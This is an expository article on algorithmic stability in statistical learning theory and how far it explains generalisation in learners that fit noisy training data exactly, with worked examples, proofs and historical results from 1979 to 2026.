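# Algorithmic stability and one-point replacement: when they explain generalisation in learners that fit their training data exactly

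## The generalisation gap, exact fitting and changes to one example

A learning procedure is algorithmically stable if its output changes little when one of its training examples is altered. Since the late 1970s, statisticians and computer scientists have used stability to bound the difference between a learned rule's error on its training data and its error on new data. These bounds are easiest to obtain for procedures that avoid fitting the data too closely. Many modern procedures fit every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels, yet some still predict well. How much stability can explain about these procedures depends a good deal on which change one measures and where.

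### Sample, loss and risk

A training sample $S=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ consists of $n$ examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. In prediction problems, each example is a pair $Z_i=(X_i,Y_i)$ of an input and a label, such as an image and the word "cat". A learner $A$ turns the sample into a predictor $A(S)$. A loss $\ell(f,z)\ge 0$ scores the predictor $f$ on the example $z$. The loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one in classification, and the squared difference between prediction and label in regression.

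The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new example, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f,Z)$. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the sample:

$$R_S(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f,Z_i).$$

The generalisation gap is the difference $R(A(S))-R_S(A(S))$.

The generalisation gap compares a predictor's performance on training data and new data, so a poor predictor can have a small gap if it does about equally badly on both. Judging how good a predictor is requires two more quantities. The Bayes risk $R^*$ is the lowest risk that any predictor can reach. It is positive when labels are noisy, meaning that the same input can appear with different labels. The excess risk, $R(A(S))-R^*$, is how much worse the learned predictor does on new data than the best possible predictor. It can also be measured against the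 best predictor in a stated class. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) mentions that some people use "excess risk" to mean the generalisation gap.

For example, suppose inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The correct label is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below, but each label flips with probability 0.1, so the Bayes risk is 0.1. A predictor that answers 1 above a threshold $t$ and 0 below it has risk $0.1+0.8\,|t-0.5|$, because between $t$ and 0.5 it errs with probability 0.9, while the best rule errs with probability 0.1. Suppose a sample of 20 has two flipped labels, a 1 at input 0.20 and a 0 at input 0.57, and the inputs on either side of 0.57 are 0.45 and 0.63. The learner picks the threshold with the fewest training errors, or the midpoint if a whole range does equally well. The correct threshold, 0.5, makes two errors. Any threshold between 0.57 and 0.63 makes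 only one, so the learner returns 0.60. The resulting predictor has empirical risk 1/20, or 0.05, and risk 0.18, so the generalisation gap is 0.13 and the excess risk is 0.08.

### Why the training error misleads

For a predictor that somebody fixed before looking at the data, the empirical risk is a good guide. The $n$ losses are then independent, each has mean $R(f)$, and their average settles near that mean. With losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

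$$R(f)-R_S(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$ the right-hand side is about 0.039.

This argument fails for $A(S)$ because, as Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Stability I*, the same observations are used to select the model and to score it. Every term $\ell(A(S),Z_i)$ depends on the whole sample through $A(S)$, so the terms are no longer independent, and their expected value is no longer the risk. In the small example, the threshold 0.5, which does not depend on the sample, had a training error of 0.10, exactly its risk. The learner chose the threshold 0.60 because it fits the wrong label at 0.57, which also makes its training error too low.

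Selection can distort the estimate much more than this. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) constructs a problem in which the learner must choose a vector of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions. Each example is a random mask that blanks out each coordinate independently with probability 1/2, and the loss is the length of what remains of the vector. The zero vector is best, with risk 0. But if $d$ exceeds $2^n$, then with probability above 0.63 all $n$ masks blank out some common coordinate. The unit vector along that coordinate has empirical risk 0 and risk 1/2. With ten examples, slightly more than a thousand coordinates are enough. The estimate is unreliable only because the vector was chosen after seeing the masks; Hoeffding's inequality would have applied to a vector fixed in advance.

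### Bounding a whole class, or bounding the learner

One remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every predictor the learner might return. Suppose it chooses from a finite class $\mathcal F$. The probability that at least one member has a gap above a given size is at most $|\mathcal F|$ times the bound for a single member. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

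$$R(f)-R_S(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Allowing a million candidate predictors raises the earlier figure only from 0.039 to 0.092. Bounds of this kind are called uniform convergence bounds. Bounds for infinite classes replace $\ln|\mathcal F|$ with another measure of size, most often the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

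VC bounds become large when the hypothesis class is rich. Hardt and Recht describe a well-known experiment that replaces all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories, with random ones and then trains a standard neural network in the usual way. The training loss still goes to zero, while the test error is 90%, as bad as guessing. Because a VC bound holds for every distribution of the data, it must also cover this random-label case, where the gap is 0.9. It therefore gives almost no guarantee for the same network trained on the true labels.

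Small classes have the opposite weakness, since they may contain no good predictor. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that has been observed at three inputs, where it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Straight lines (in arithmetic modulo 19) form a class of 361 functions, one of which fits these values. Cubics with two coefficients fixed in advance form another class of 361, and one of those also fits. At input 0, the line predicts 0 and the cubic predicts 9. Class size controls the generalisation gap equally well in both cases, but it doesn't indicate which class suits the problem.

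The other remedy keeps the class unchanged and studies the learner. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) contrast this approach with uniform convergence, which bounds the probability that $\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|R_S(f)-R(f)|$ is large. They instead bound the probability that $|R_S(A(S))-R(A(S))|$ is large, where $A(S)$ is the one predictor that the algorithm returns, arguing that an algorithm may never explore most of the space available to it.

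Suppose the predictor hardly changes when an independent example replaces $Z_i$. Then its loss at $Z_i$ is close to that of a predictor trained without $Z_i$, for which $Z_i is as good as new data. If this holds for every $i$, the average training loss must be close to the risk. This argument does not depend on the size of the class. Uniform stability, the strictest common version of this condition, limits the change in loss at every test point and for every sample.

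Stability analysis proved useful early on for $k$-nearest-neighbour rules, which predict from the labels of the $k$ closest training inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that uniform convergence cannot work for these rules, because the class of predictors they can produce has unbounded complexity. But each training example affects the rule's predictions only in its own neighbourhood. Stability does not ensure accuracy, since a learner that ignores the data and always returns the same predictor is perfectly stable but usually predicts badly.

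### Interpolating learners

An interpolating learner is one whose output has zero loss on every training example. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, write the condition as $\hat f(x_i)=y_i$ for all $i$. The oldest example is the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input and so reproduces every training label, provided no two training inputs coincide.

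On the sample of 20 above, this rule fits both wrong labels. If the neighbours of 0.20 are 0.16 and 0.26, it predicts 1 between 0.18 and 0.23, and 0 everywhere else up to 0.60. It therefore disagrees with the best rule on intervals of total length 0.15, which gives a risk of $0.1+0.8\times0.15=0.22$.

| Predictor | Empirical risk | Risk | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
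| Learned threshold, 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

In the last row the gap equals the risk, as it does for every interpolating learner, because the training risk is zero. The risk is never below the Bayes risk $R^*$, so with noisy labels the gap stays at or above $R^*$ however large the sample grows. In the example, no valid bound on the gap can drop below 0.1. Belkin and colleagues concluded that stability analyses, like the standard uses of class-wide bounds, are ill suited to learners with zero training risk and positive true risk. That is surely right about bounds that are meant to shrink to zero, but it leaves open whether some measure of sensitivity could control the excess risk, which can still vanish.

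The excess over the Bayes risk does vanish for some learners that fit noisy labels exactly, a phenomenon known as benign overfitting. It generally does not vanish for the nearest-neighbour rule, whose risk tends to at most twice the Bayes risk, here 0.18. Exact fitting is common in practice, although older textbooks treated it as a sufficient reason to reject a method. One network that Hardt and Recht report, with about 1.6 million parameters, was trained on 50,000 images without any explicit regularisation. It classified all of them correctly and 85.75% of the test images, so its gap in classification error is about 0.14. Exact fitting is not a requirement, however, and Belkin (2021) points out in *Fit without fear* that some regularisation is provably better in certain models.

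The contrast between class-wide bounds and stability is also less clear for interpolating learners than it seems, because the class can be restricted to predictors with zero training error. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) contains a linear problem in which class-wide bounds based on the predictor's norm cannot show any learning, but a bound over low-norm predictors with zero training error can. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) reports a more mixed result under label noise. The ordinary class-wide bound becomes vacuous, while the bound over interpolating predictors settles at a constant even though the true excess risk goes to zero.

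### Deleting an example and replacing it

There are two usual ways to alter one example. Deletion gives $S^{\setminus i}$, the sample without $Z_i$, which has size $n-1$. Replacement gives $S^{(i)}$, in which a fresh example $Z_i'$, drawn independently from the same distribution, takes the place of $Z_i$ while the other $n-1$ examples stay as they are. Deletion has the practical advantage that anyone can carry it out on the data at hand. Replacement suits proofs better: $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ have the same size and the same distribution, so one can exchange their roles inside an expectation.

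Bousquet and Elisseeff use the triangle inequality to derive stability to replacement from stability to deletion. Removing the $i$-th example from either $S$ or $S^{(i)}$ leaves $S^{\setminus i}$, so if a deletion changes the loss at any point by at most $\beta$, a replacement changes it by at most $2\beta$. The converse is false, since a learner that returns one constant predictor for even $n$ and a different one for odd $n$ is unaffected by any replacement but changes its output after every deletion. The derivation also needs the deletion bound to hold at every point, or on average at a fresh one. A bound that holds only at the deleted example is not enough, because the argument must also compare the losses at $Z_i$ after training on $S^{(i)}$ and on $S^{\setminus i}$, and $Z_i$ belongs to neither. This is probably why *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) describes stability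 to deletion as typically the stronger property, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the two incomparable in general.

### Where to measure the change

Having altered an example, one can look at the prediction at the altered example itself or at an independent new input. Training-point sensitivity is the change at $X_i$ when $Z_i$ goes. Fresh-point sensitivity is the mean squared change at a new input $X$ under replacement,

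$$\beta_2=\mathbb{E}\big[(A(S)(X)-A(S^{(i)})(X))^2\big],$$

with the average running over the sample, the replacement and $X$. Both concern changes to the training data; whether a finished predictor keeps its answer when somebody perturbs the test input, as in work on adversarial examples, is a different property.

The two numbers can be far apart. In the sample of 20, replacing the mislabelled example at 0.20 with a fresh one at 0.80 that has its correct label, 1, flips the nearest-neighbour prediction at 0.20 from 1 to 0, the largest change possible. The prediction changes only for inputs between 0.18 and 0.23, so the mean squared change at a fresh point is 0.05 for this replacement. The learned threshold stays at 0.60 because it never fitted the wrong label, so its predictions don't change anywhere.

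Replacing one training example can change a predictor substantially at fresh points while barely changing its average error. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues this for linear regression with more parameters than examples, where a single example can strongly affect the fitted predictor along a direction in which the inputs hardly vary.

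## From leave-one-out estimates to uniform and replace-one stability, 1979 to 2010

Altering one example began as a way to estimate error. In *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, Devroye and Wagner (1979) wanted to estimate a learned classifier's risk accurately from the sample alone. Extra labelled observations would make this easy, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to fresh data, but statisticians rarely have them and usually add any they do have to the training sample. Devroye and Wagner therefore looked for an estimate with a guarantee that holds for every distribution and involves only known quantities, such as the sample size and the number of classes.

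Their main candidate was the leave-one-out error, which they called the deleted estimate:

$$R_{\rm loo}(S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),Z_i).$$

Each term in the leave-one-out estimate tests a predictor on the one example left out of its training data, so the estimate's expected value is exactly the expected risk of the same learner trained on $n-1$ examples. But the estimate can vary a lot from sample to sample, because the $n$ predictors share almost all their training data and can all be wrong at the same time.

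A second paper of the same year, *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, deals with rules that classify by voting. In the simplest of these, every training example within distance $r$ of a new input votes for its own label. If $r$ is smaller than the distance between any two training inputs, each training input receives only its own vote. The training error is then zero whatever the risk is. For the leave-one-out error, Devroye and Wagner proved that any classification rule that ignores the order of its examples satisfies

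$$\mathbb{E}\big(R_{\rm loo}(S)-R(A(S))\big)^2\le\frac1{2n}+3\,\mathbb{P}\big[A(S)(X)\ne A(S^{\setminus i})(X)\big],$$

where $X$ is a new input. The last term is a measure of stability, namely the probability that deleting one example changes the prediction at a fresh point. For the simple voting rule it is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, since a deletion matters only when the vote is almost tied.

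Ties, however, can make the leave-one-out error differ greatly from the risk. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs, $n$ is even, and $r is so large that every example votes on every input. If exactly half the labels are 1, deleting an example puts its label in the minority, so the rule mispredicts every deleted example. The leave-one-out error is then 1, although the risk is 1/2. With 100 examples, an even split occurs in about 8% of samples.

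### The replacement identity

Leave-one-out error requires training $n$ times, and what most people have at hand is the training error. Replacement gives an exact expression for how far the training error falls short of the risk on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S))-R_S(A(S))\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)-\ell(A(S),Z_i)\big].$$

The proof uses a second sample $Z_1',\dots,Z_n'$, independent of $S$ and from the same distribution. Replacing $Z_i$ in $S$ with $Z_i'$ gives $S^{(i)}$.

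1. The example $Z_i'$ is new to $A(S)$. Its expected loss is therefore the expected risk: $\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),Z_i')$ for every $i$.
2. Since $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$ are independent draws from one distribution, exchanging them leaves every expectation unchanged. The exchange turns $S$ into $S^{(i)}$ and $Z_i'$ into $Z_i$. Hence $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),Z_i')=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)$.
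3. Averaging over $i$ gives $\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)$.
4. By definition, $\mathbb{E}\,R_S(A(S))=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),Z_i)$. Subtracting this from the previous line gives the identity.

Bousquet and Elisseeff state the identity for learners that ignore the order of the examples. All the terms are then equal, so a single $i$ is enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the averaged form, which does not require this assumption.

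Both sides of the equation can be computed in a small case. Let the examples be numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, let the learner return their mean, and let the loss be the squared distance from the returned number to the example. The expected loss is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$ on a new example and $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$ on a training example, so the expected gap is $2\sigma^2/n$. The training loss is lower because each number pulls the mean slightly towards itself. The right-hand side gives the same gap, because the mean of $S^{(i)}$ no longer includes $Z_i$ and the expected loss at $Z_i$ therefore rises from $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$ to $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$.

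However, the identity concerns an expected value, in which large positive and negative gaps on different samples could cancel. Bounds that hold for almost every sample need stronger assumptions.

### Uniform stability and the penalty

Computing the right-hand side exactly is seldom possible, since it depends on the unknown distribution. One can instead bound the change in loss in the worst case. Uniform stability $\gamma$ is the smallest number such that

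$$\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)\big|\le\gamma$$

for every sample, every replacement, every $i$ and every test point $z$. Each term of the identity then lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, so the expected gap does too. Bousquet and Elisseeff define the notion with deletion and a bound $\beta$, which gives $\gamma\le2\beta$. In the example of the mean, with numbers between 0 and 1, one replacement moves the mean by at most $1/n$ and the squared loss by at most $2/n$. The true expected gap is at most $1/(2n)$, since $\sigma^2\le1/4$, so here the worst case overstates it at least fourfold.

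The definition is useless for a classifier that outputs only labels and is scored as right or wrong. Its loss can change only by 0 or 1, so if $\gamma$ is below 1, no replacement changes any prediction. Since $n$ replacements can turn any sample into any other, the learner must always return the same predictor. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by studying classifiers with a real-valued output whose sign gives the label, and by using a loss that rises gradually as the output approaches the wrong side of zero.

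Their main examples are kernel methods with a penalty. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and it comes with a space of functions and a norm $\|f\|$ that is larger for functions that vary more. In this space $f(x)$ is the inner product of $f$ with the function $k(x,\cdot)$. If $k(x,x)\le\kappa^2$ for all $x$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore gives $|f(x)|\le\kappa\|f\|$. Two functions that are close in norm thus make similar predictions everywhere. The learner minimises

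$$F(g)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\ell(g,Z_j)+\lambda\|g\|^2,$$

where the loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most $L$ times the change in the prediction. The proof that follows is a slight rearrangement of theirs.

Let $f$ minimise $F$, and let $f'$ minimise $F'$, which is $F$ without the term for $Z_i$. The penalty makes both objectives curve upwards, so each exceeds its minimum by at least $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the minimiser:

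$$F(f')\ge F(f)+\lambda\|f-f'\|^2,\qquad F'(f)\ge F'(f')+\lambda\|f-f'\|^2.$$

Adding these cancels everything that $F$ and $F'$ have in common and leaves only the deleted example:

$$2\lambda\|f-f'\|^2\le\frac1n\big(\ell(f',Z_i)-\ell(f,Z_i)\big)\le\frac Ln\,|f'(X_i)-f(X_i)|\le\frac{L\kappa}{n}\|f-f'\|.$$

Dividing by $\|f-f'\|$ shows that the two functions are at most $L\kappa/(2\lambda n)$ apart. At any test point the predictions then differ by at most $\kappa$ times this distance, and the losses by at most a further factor $L$, so

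$$\beta\le\frac{L^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n},\qquad \gamma\le\frac{L^2\kappa^2}{\lambda n}.$$

$F'$ still divides by $n$ although only $n-1$ examples remain, so $f'$ comes from training on $S^{\setminus i}$ with a slightly larger penalty. This doesn't affect the bound on $\gamma$, because $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ lead to the same $f'$.

With $L=\kappa=1$ and 10,000 examples the bounds are as follows.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Bound for deletion, $1/(2\lambda n)$ | Bound on $\gamma$ and on the expected gap |
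|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 5 | 10 |

Capping the loss at 1 when scoring cannot increase any of the changes, and it keeps the gap from exceeding 1, so the guarantee is already empty at $\lambda=0.0001$. As $\lambda$ tends to zero, the bound grows without limit. If the function space can fit the sample exactly, and the loss is zero only for an exact fit, the learned function meanwhile tends to the minimum-norm interpolator, so the bound is empty for the learner we want to understand.

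The bound is tight for the worst sample. Suppose all inputs are identical, so that a predictor is a single number $w$, and let the labels be $+1$ or $-1$ with loss $|w-y|$. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative labels, the minimiser is $w=(n_+-n_-)/(2\lambda n)$ as long as this lies between $-1$ and 1. With 10,000 examples, $\lambda=0.0001$ and 5,000 labels of each kind, $w$ is 0. Changing one label from $-1$ to $+1$ moves it to 1, exactly as far as the bound allows. This learner cannot interpolate, though, and an infinite upper bound doesn't prove that an interpolating learner is unstable.

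Bousquet and Elisseeff thought the limitation was fundamental. In their view, a learner that is stable in this sense must depart significantly from minimising the training error and accept training errors up to about the level of the noise. When a learner simply minimises the training error, that error is far too optimistic, and they saw no hope of getting good bounds for such a learner with their method.

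### Weaker notions

Uniform stability takes a maximum over samples and another over test points, and both can be misleading. In the last example, if the labels are fair coin flips, one replacement can change $w$ only when the two counts differ by at most 2, which happens in about 2.4% of samples. Between 1999 and 2010, several groups proposed definitions that use averages or allow exceptional samples.

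| Notion | Alteration | What must stay small | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Deletion or replacement | Change in loss at every point, for every sample | All the notions below |
| Hypothesis | Deletion | Mean absolute change in loss at a fresh point | Leave-one-out error is close to risk; error stability on average |
| Pointwise hypothesis, or cross-validation leave-one-out | Deletion | Absolute change in loss at the deleted example, on average or for most samples | Training error is close to leave-one-out error |
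| Training | Replacement | For most samples, change in loss at the example put in, and in average loss on the $n-1$ shared examples | Small expected gap; error stability for most samples |
| Error | Deletion or replacement | Change in risk | Risk differs little between similar samples |
| Average replace-one | Replacement | Average signed change in loss at the replaced example | Equals the expected gap |

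The stability notions weaker than uniform stability are only partially ordered by strength. Hypothesis stability generalises the probability in Devroye and Wagner's bound. It implies error stability on average over samples, because the absolute change in average loss is at most the average absolute change in loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition of error stability requires the bound to hold for every sample, which hypothesis stability does not imply.

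Neither hypothesis stability nor error stability ensures that the training error is close to the risk. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, show this with a rule that returns the recorded label at each training input and the label 1 everywhere else. Suppose 30% of examples have the label $-1$ and no two inputs coincide. Deleting an example can change the prediction only at that input, so neither the loss at a fresh point nor the risk changes. The rule is therefore perfectly stable in both senses, yet its training error is 0 and its risk is 0.3. Its leave-one-out error is close to 0.3, as Devroye and Wagner's bound requires.

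Pointwise hypothesis stability has the opposite limitation. It keeps the training error close to the leave-one-out error, but does not ensure that either is close to the risk. Suppose the correct label is always 1. Given an even number of examples, a learner predicts 1 at its training inputs and 0 elsewhere; given an odd number, it predicts 0 at its training inputs and 1 elsewhere. Deleting $Z_i$ switches the sample size between even and odd and also makes $X_i$ a new input, so the prediction at $X_i$ never changes. The learner therefore has perfect pointwise stability, but the gap (risk minus training error) is 1 for even $n$ and $-1$ for odd $n$.

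This learner is a counterexample to a bound that Bousquet and Elisseeff state for the training error assuming only pointwise hypothesis stability. Their proof fails where it moves from deleting an example to replacing it, because pointwise hypothesis stability bounds the change in loss only at the deleted example. Hypothesis stability justifies that step, so the proof works under both assumptions, and the mean squared gap is then of order $1/n$ plus the two stability terms.

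Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), whose memo became a journal article in 2006, likewise combine two conditions. They can be read off from the decomposition

$$R(A(S))-R_S(A(S))=\big[R(A(S))-R_{\rm loo}(S)\big]+\big[R_{\rm loo}(S)-R_S(A(S))\big].$$

Cross-validation leave-one-out stability, which requires pointwise hypothesis stability of most samples, makes the second bracket small, and a separate condition on the leave-one-out error makes the first bracket small. Neither condition is sufficient by itself, because the memorising rule satisfies only the condition on the leave-one-out error and the alternating rule satisfies only the stability condition.

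When an example is replaced rather than removed, one condition bounds the average change in loss both at the replaced example and at a fresh point. Kutin and Niyogi's cross-validation stability requires that, for most samples, the loss at a fresh example changes little when that example enters the sample. To compare the losses of $A(S)$ and $A(S^{(i)})$ at a fresh point $Z$, put $Z$ in the $i$-th place of each sample. Both then become the same third sample, and each step is a replacement measured at the example put in. The average change at a fresh point is therefore at most twice the average change at a replaced one. Replacement keeps the sample size fixed, so the alternating rule cannot meet the condition through a change in size, and its loss at the replaced example changes by 1. The memorising rule shows that the converse fails, since a small average change at a fresh point does not imply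 a small one at the replaced example.

Training stability adds a condition on the average loss over the $n-1$ shared examples. It is weaker than requiring that, for most samples, the loss does not change much at any test point. Kutin and Niyogi show the difference with a learner that fits thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 to noise-free labels. It places its threshold between the largest input labelled $-1$ and the smallest labelled $+1$, at a position that depends on the average of all the inputs. Any replacement shifts the threshold a little, so some test point always changes sides and its loss changes by 1, but few fresh points are affected. For a classifier that never makes a training error, the probability that the loss changes at the inserted example equals the expected risk. For this rule, the expected risk is about $1/(2n)$ if the inputs are uniform and the true threshold is 0.5,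 which contradicts Kutin and Niyogi's claim that a finite VC dimension makes this probability exponentially small in $n$.

Average replace-one stability allows changes of opposite sign to cancel. By the replacement identity it equals the expected gap, so it is the weakest notion that still bears on the training error. *Stability Results in Learning Theory* (Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio, 2005) uses a close relative. An example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows how much can cancel. The data are zeros and ones, and the learner is meant to return the more frequent digit. It does so if the majority is clear, but for nearly balanced samples (with 1,000 examples, between 47.4% and 52.6% ones) it returns 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Both answers are then nearly equally good, so the gap is small. But deleting a single 1 from such a sample reverses the answer, and for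 fair coin flips the mean absolute change in loss at a deleted example stays near 1/4 or above as $n$ grows.

### Stability and learnability

For a learner that minimises the empirical risk over a class, some of these distinctions disappear. Deleting $Z_i$ cannot reduce the loss at $Z_i$. If it did, the new predictor would have a smaller loss at $Z_i$ and no greater total loss on the other examples, so the old one would not have been the minimiser. The change in loss at a deleted example is therefore never negative, and its mean absolute value equals the expected leave-one-out error minus the expected training error. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that, in classification and regression, such a learner is consistent, meaning that its risk tends to the lowest in the class, if and only if it has cross-validation leave-one-out stability.

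Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected that the necessity half of this argument relies on uniform convergence. It therefore applies only where uniform convergence already determines which problems are learnable, so stability identifies no additional ones. They considered a more general setting, in which a hypothesis can be any object and the loss can be any bounded function of hypothesis and example. A problem is learnable in this setting if some rule's expected risk converges to the lowest in the class at a rate that holds for every distribution.

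In their problem of random masks, a unit vector can have empirical risk 0 and risk 1/2, which shows that class-wide convergence is not necessary. With infinitely many coordinates, such a vector exists for any sample size. To prevent a tie-breaking rule from choosing the zero vector instead, they add a small term that pulls each coordinate towards 1, with weights that halve from one coordinate to the next. The empirical risk then has a unique minimiser, whose risk is still at least 1/2, while the zero vector's is 0.01.

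A penalty solves the problem. The loss is convex and changes by little more than the distance between two vectors, so the proof for kernels carries over with $\kappa=1$ and $L$ close to 1. Let $g$ be any fixed vector. The expected risk of the learned vector exceeds its expected empirical risk by at most $\gamma$, and since it minimises the penalised objective, its empirical risk is at most $R_S(g)+\lambda\|g\|^2$. Hence

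$$\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))\le R(g)+\lambda\|g\|^2+\frac{L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\lambda=0.01$, the last two terms add up to about 0.02. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the first of them but increases the second, and the best $\lambda$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that class-wide convergence fails for vectors of length up to $r$, however small $r$ is, so the penalty does not work by shrinking the class to short vectors. A fixed limit on length cannot replace the penalty either. In the full version of the problem, the masks apply to the difference between the chosen vector and an unknown centre. The limit must shrink to 0 if the centre is zero but tend to 1 if the centre is a unit vector, so no limit suits every distribution.

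Their general theorem is that a problem is learnable if and only if it has a rule that is replace-one stable and nearly minimises the empirical risk. A rule is stable in this sense if, for every sample and test point, the change in loss from replacing one example, averaged over the choice of example, tends to zero as the sample grows. The calculation just given shows that such a rule learns, with the rule's excess over the minimal empirical risk in place of the penalty.

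To prove the other direction, we can take any rule that learns and apply it to only the first $\sqrt n$ examples. With 10,000 examples it uses 100, so replacing any of the other 9,900 has no effect. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average change in loss is at most 0.01. The risk still tends to the lowest in the class, because $\sqrt n$ grows with $n$. The unused examples serve as new data for testing the predictor, so its empirical risk is close to its risk.

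The last step is to show that no other hypothesis has a much smaller empirical risk, and it uses the assumption that the rule learns under every distribution. The sample itself defines a distribution, with probability $1/n$ on each example, from which we can draw a small subsample. The rule, trained on this subsample, must produce a predictor whose risk under that distribution is close to the lowest in the class, which is the minimal empirical risk. The subsample is also very nearly an ordinary sample from the original distribution, so the same predictor's risk under the original distribution is close to the lowest in the class. Most of the sample played no part in choosing the predictor, so its risk and empirical risk nearly agree, and the minimal empirical risk must be close to the lowest risk in the class.

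The proof of this stronger result relies on replacement, which keeps the sample size the same. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues had used deletion in the 2009 conference version, *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, and could characterise learnability only through the weak notion of stability that lets changes cancel. If one also allows randomised rules and considers their expected loss, uniform stability itself characterises learnability, because averaging over all subsets of size $\sqrt n$ spreads the influence evenly over the examples.

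The theorem shows that a stable rule exists, but the rule in the proof wastes 99% of a sample of 10,000. It doesn't imply that every rule that works well is stable. In one of their counterexamples, a hypothesis is a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 if the example belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. The learner returns the whole sample as its set, unless the sample contains a repeated value, when it returns the empty set. Under a continuous distribution, its training error is 1 and its risk is 0. Replacing an example changes the loss on the original example from 1 to 0, so the rule is unstable, yet it learns under every distribution.

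The theorem is also of little use for explaining exact fitting of noisy labels. The construction showed that in any learnable problem, the minimal empirical risk tends to the lowest risk in the class. A class that can fit every noisy sample exactly has a minimal empirical risk of 0, but its lowest risk is at least the Bayes risk, which is above 0 when labels are noisy. Such a class is therefore not learnable in this sense, and any success of an interpolating rule on it must depend on the distribution of the data.

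## What exact fitting does to stability, 2017 to 2026

Whether an interpolating rule succeeds on noisy labels depends on the data distribution, so a stability measure that ignores the distribution is poorly suited to explaining that success. Experiments with randomly labelled images gave a concrete example of this problem.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They tested several networks and also used ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, keeping each architecture, the optimiser and its settings unchanged. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly after training without explicit regularisation.

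| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
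| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily as that share grew.

The gap of 0.9 on random labels prevents uniform stability from giving a useful bound for the true labels, just as it does for VC bounds. Uniform stability also bounds the expected gap under every distribution, so $\gamma$ is at least 0.9 for the procedure that trained the small Inception network. (Training involves random choices, so the loss in the definition of $\gamma$ is averaged over them here.) The procedure is the same for the true labels, so $\gamma$ is the same too. Uniform stability therefore cannot guarantee a gap below 0.9 for the true labels, although the actual gap is 0.14.

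Zhang and colleagues object that uniform stability depends only on the algorithm, not on the data or the distribution of the labels. Hardt and Recht add that relabelling the data leaves uniform stability unchanged, and conclude that it cannot explain why large deep models generalise. Their conclusion follows directly from the definition, which takes a maximum over all samples, including randomly labelled ones.

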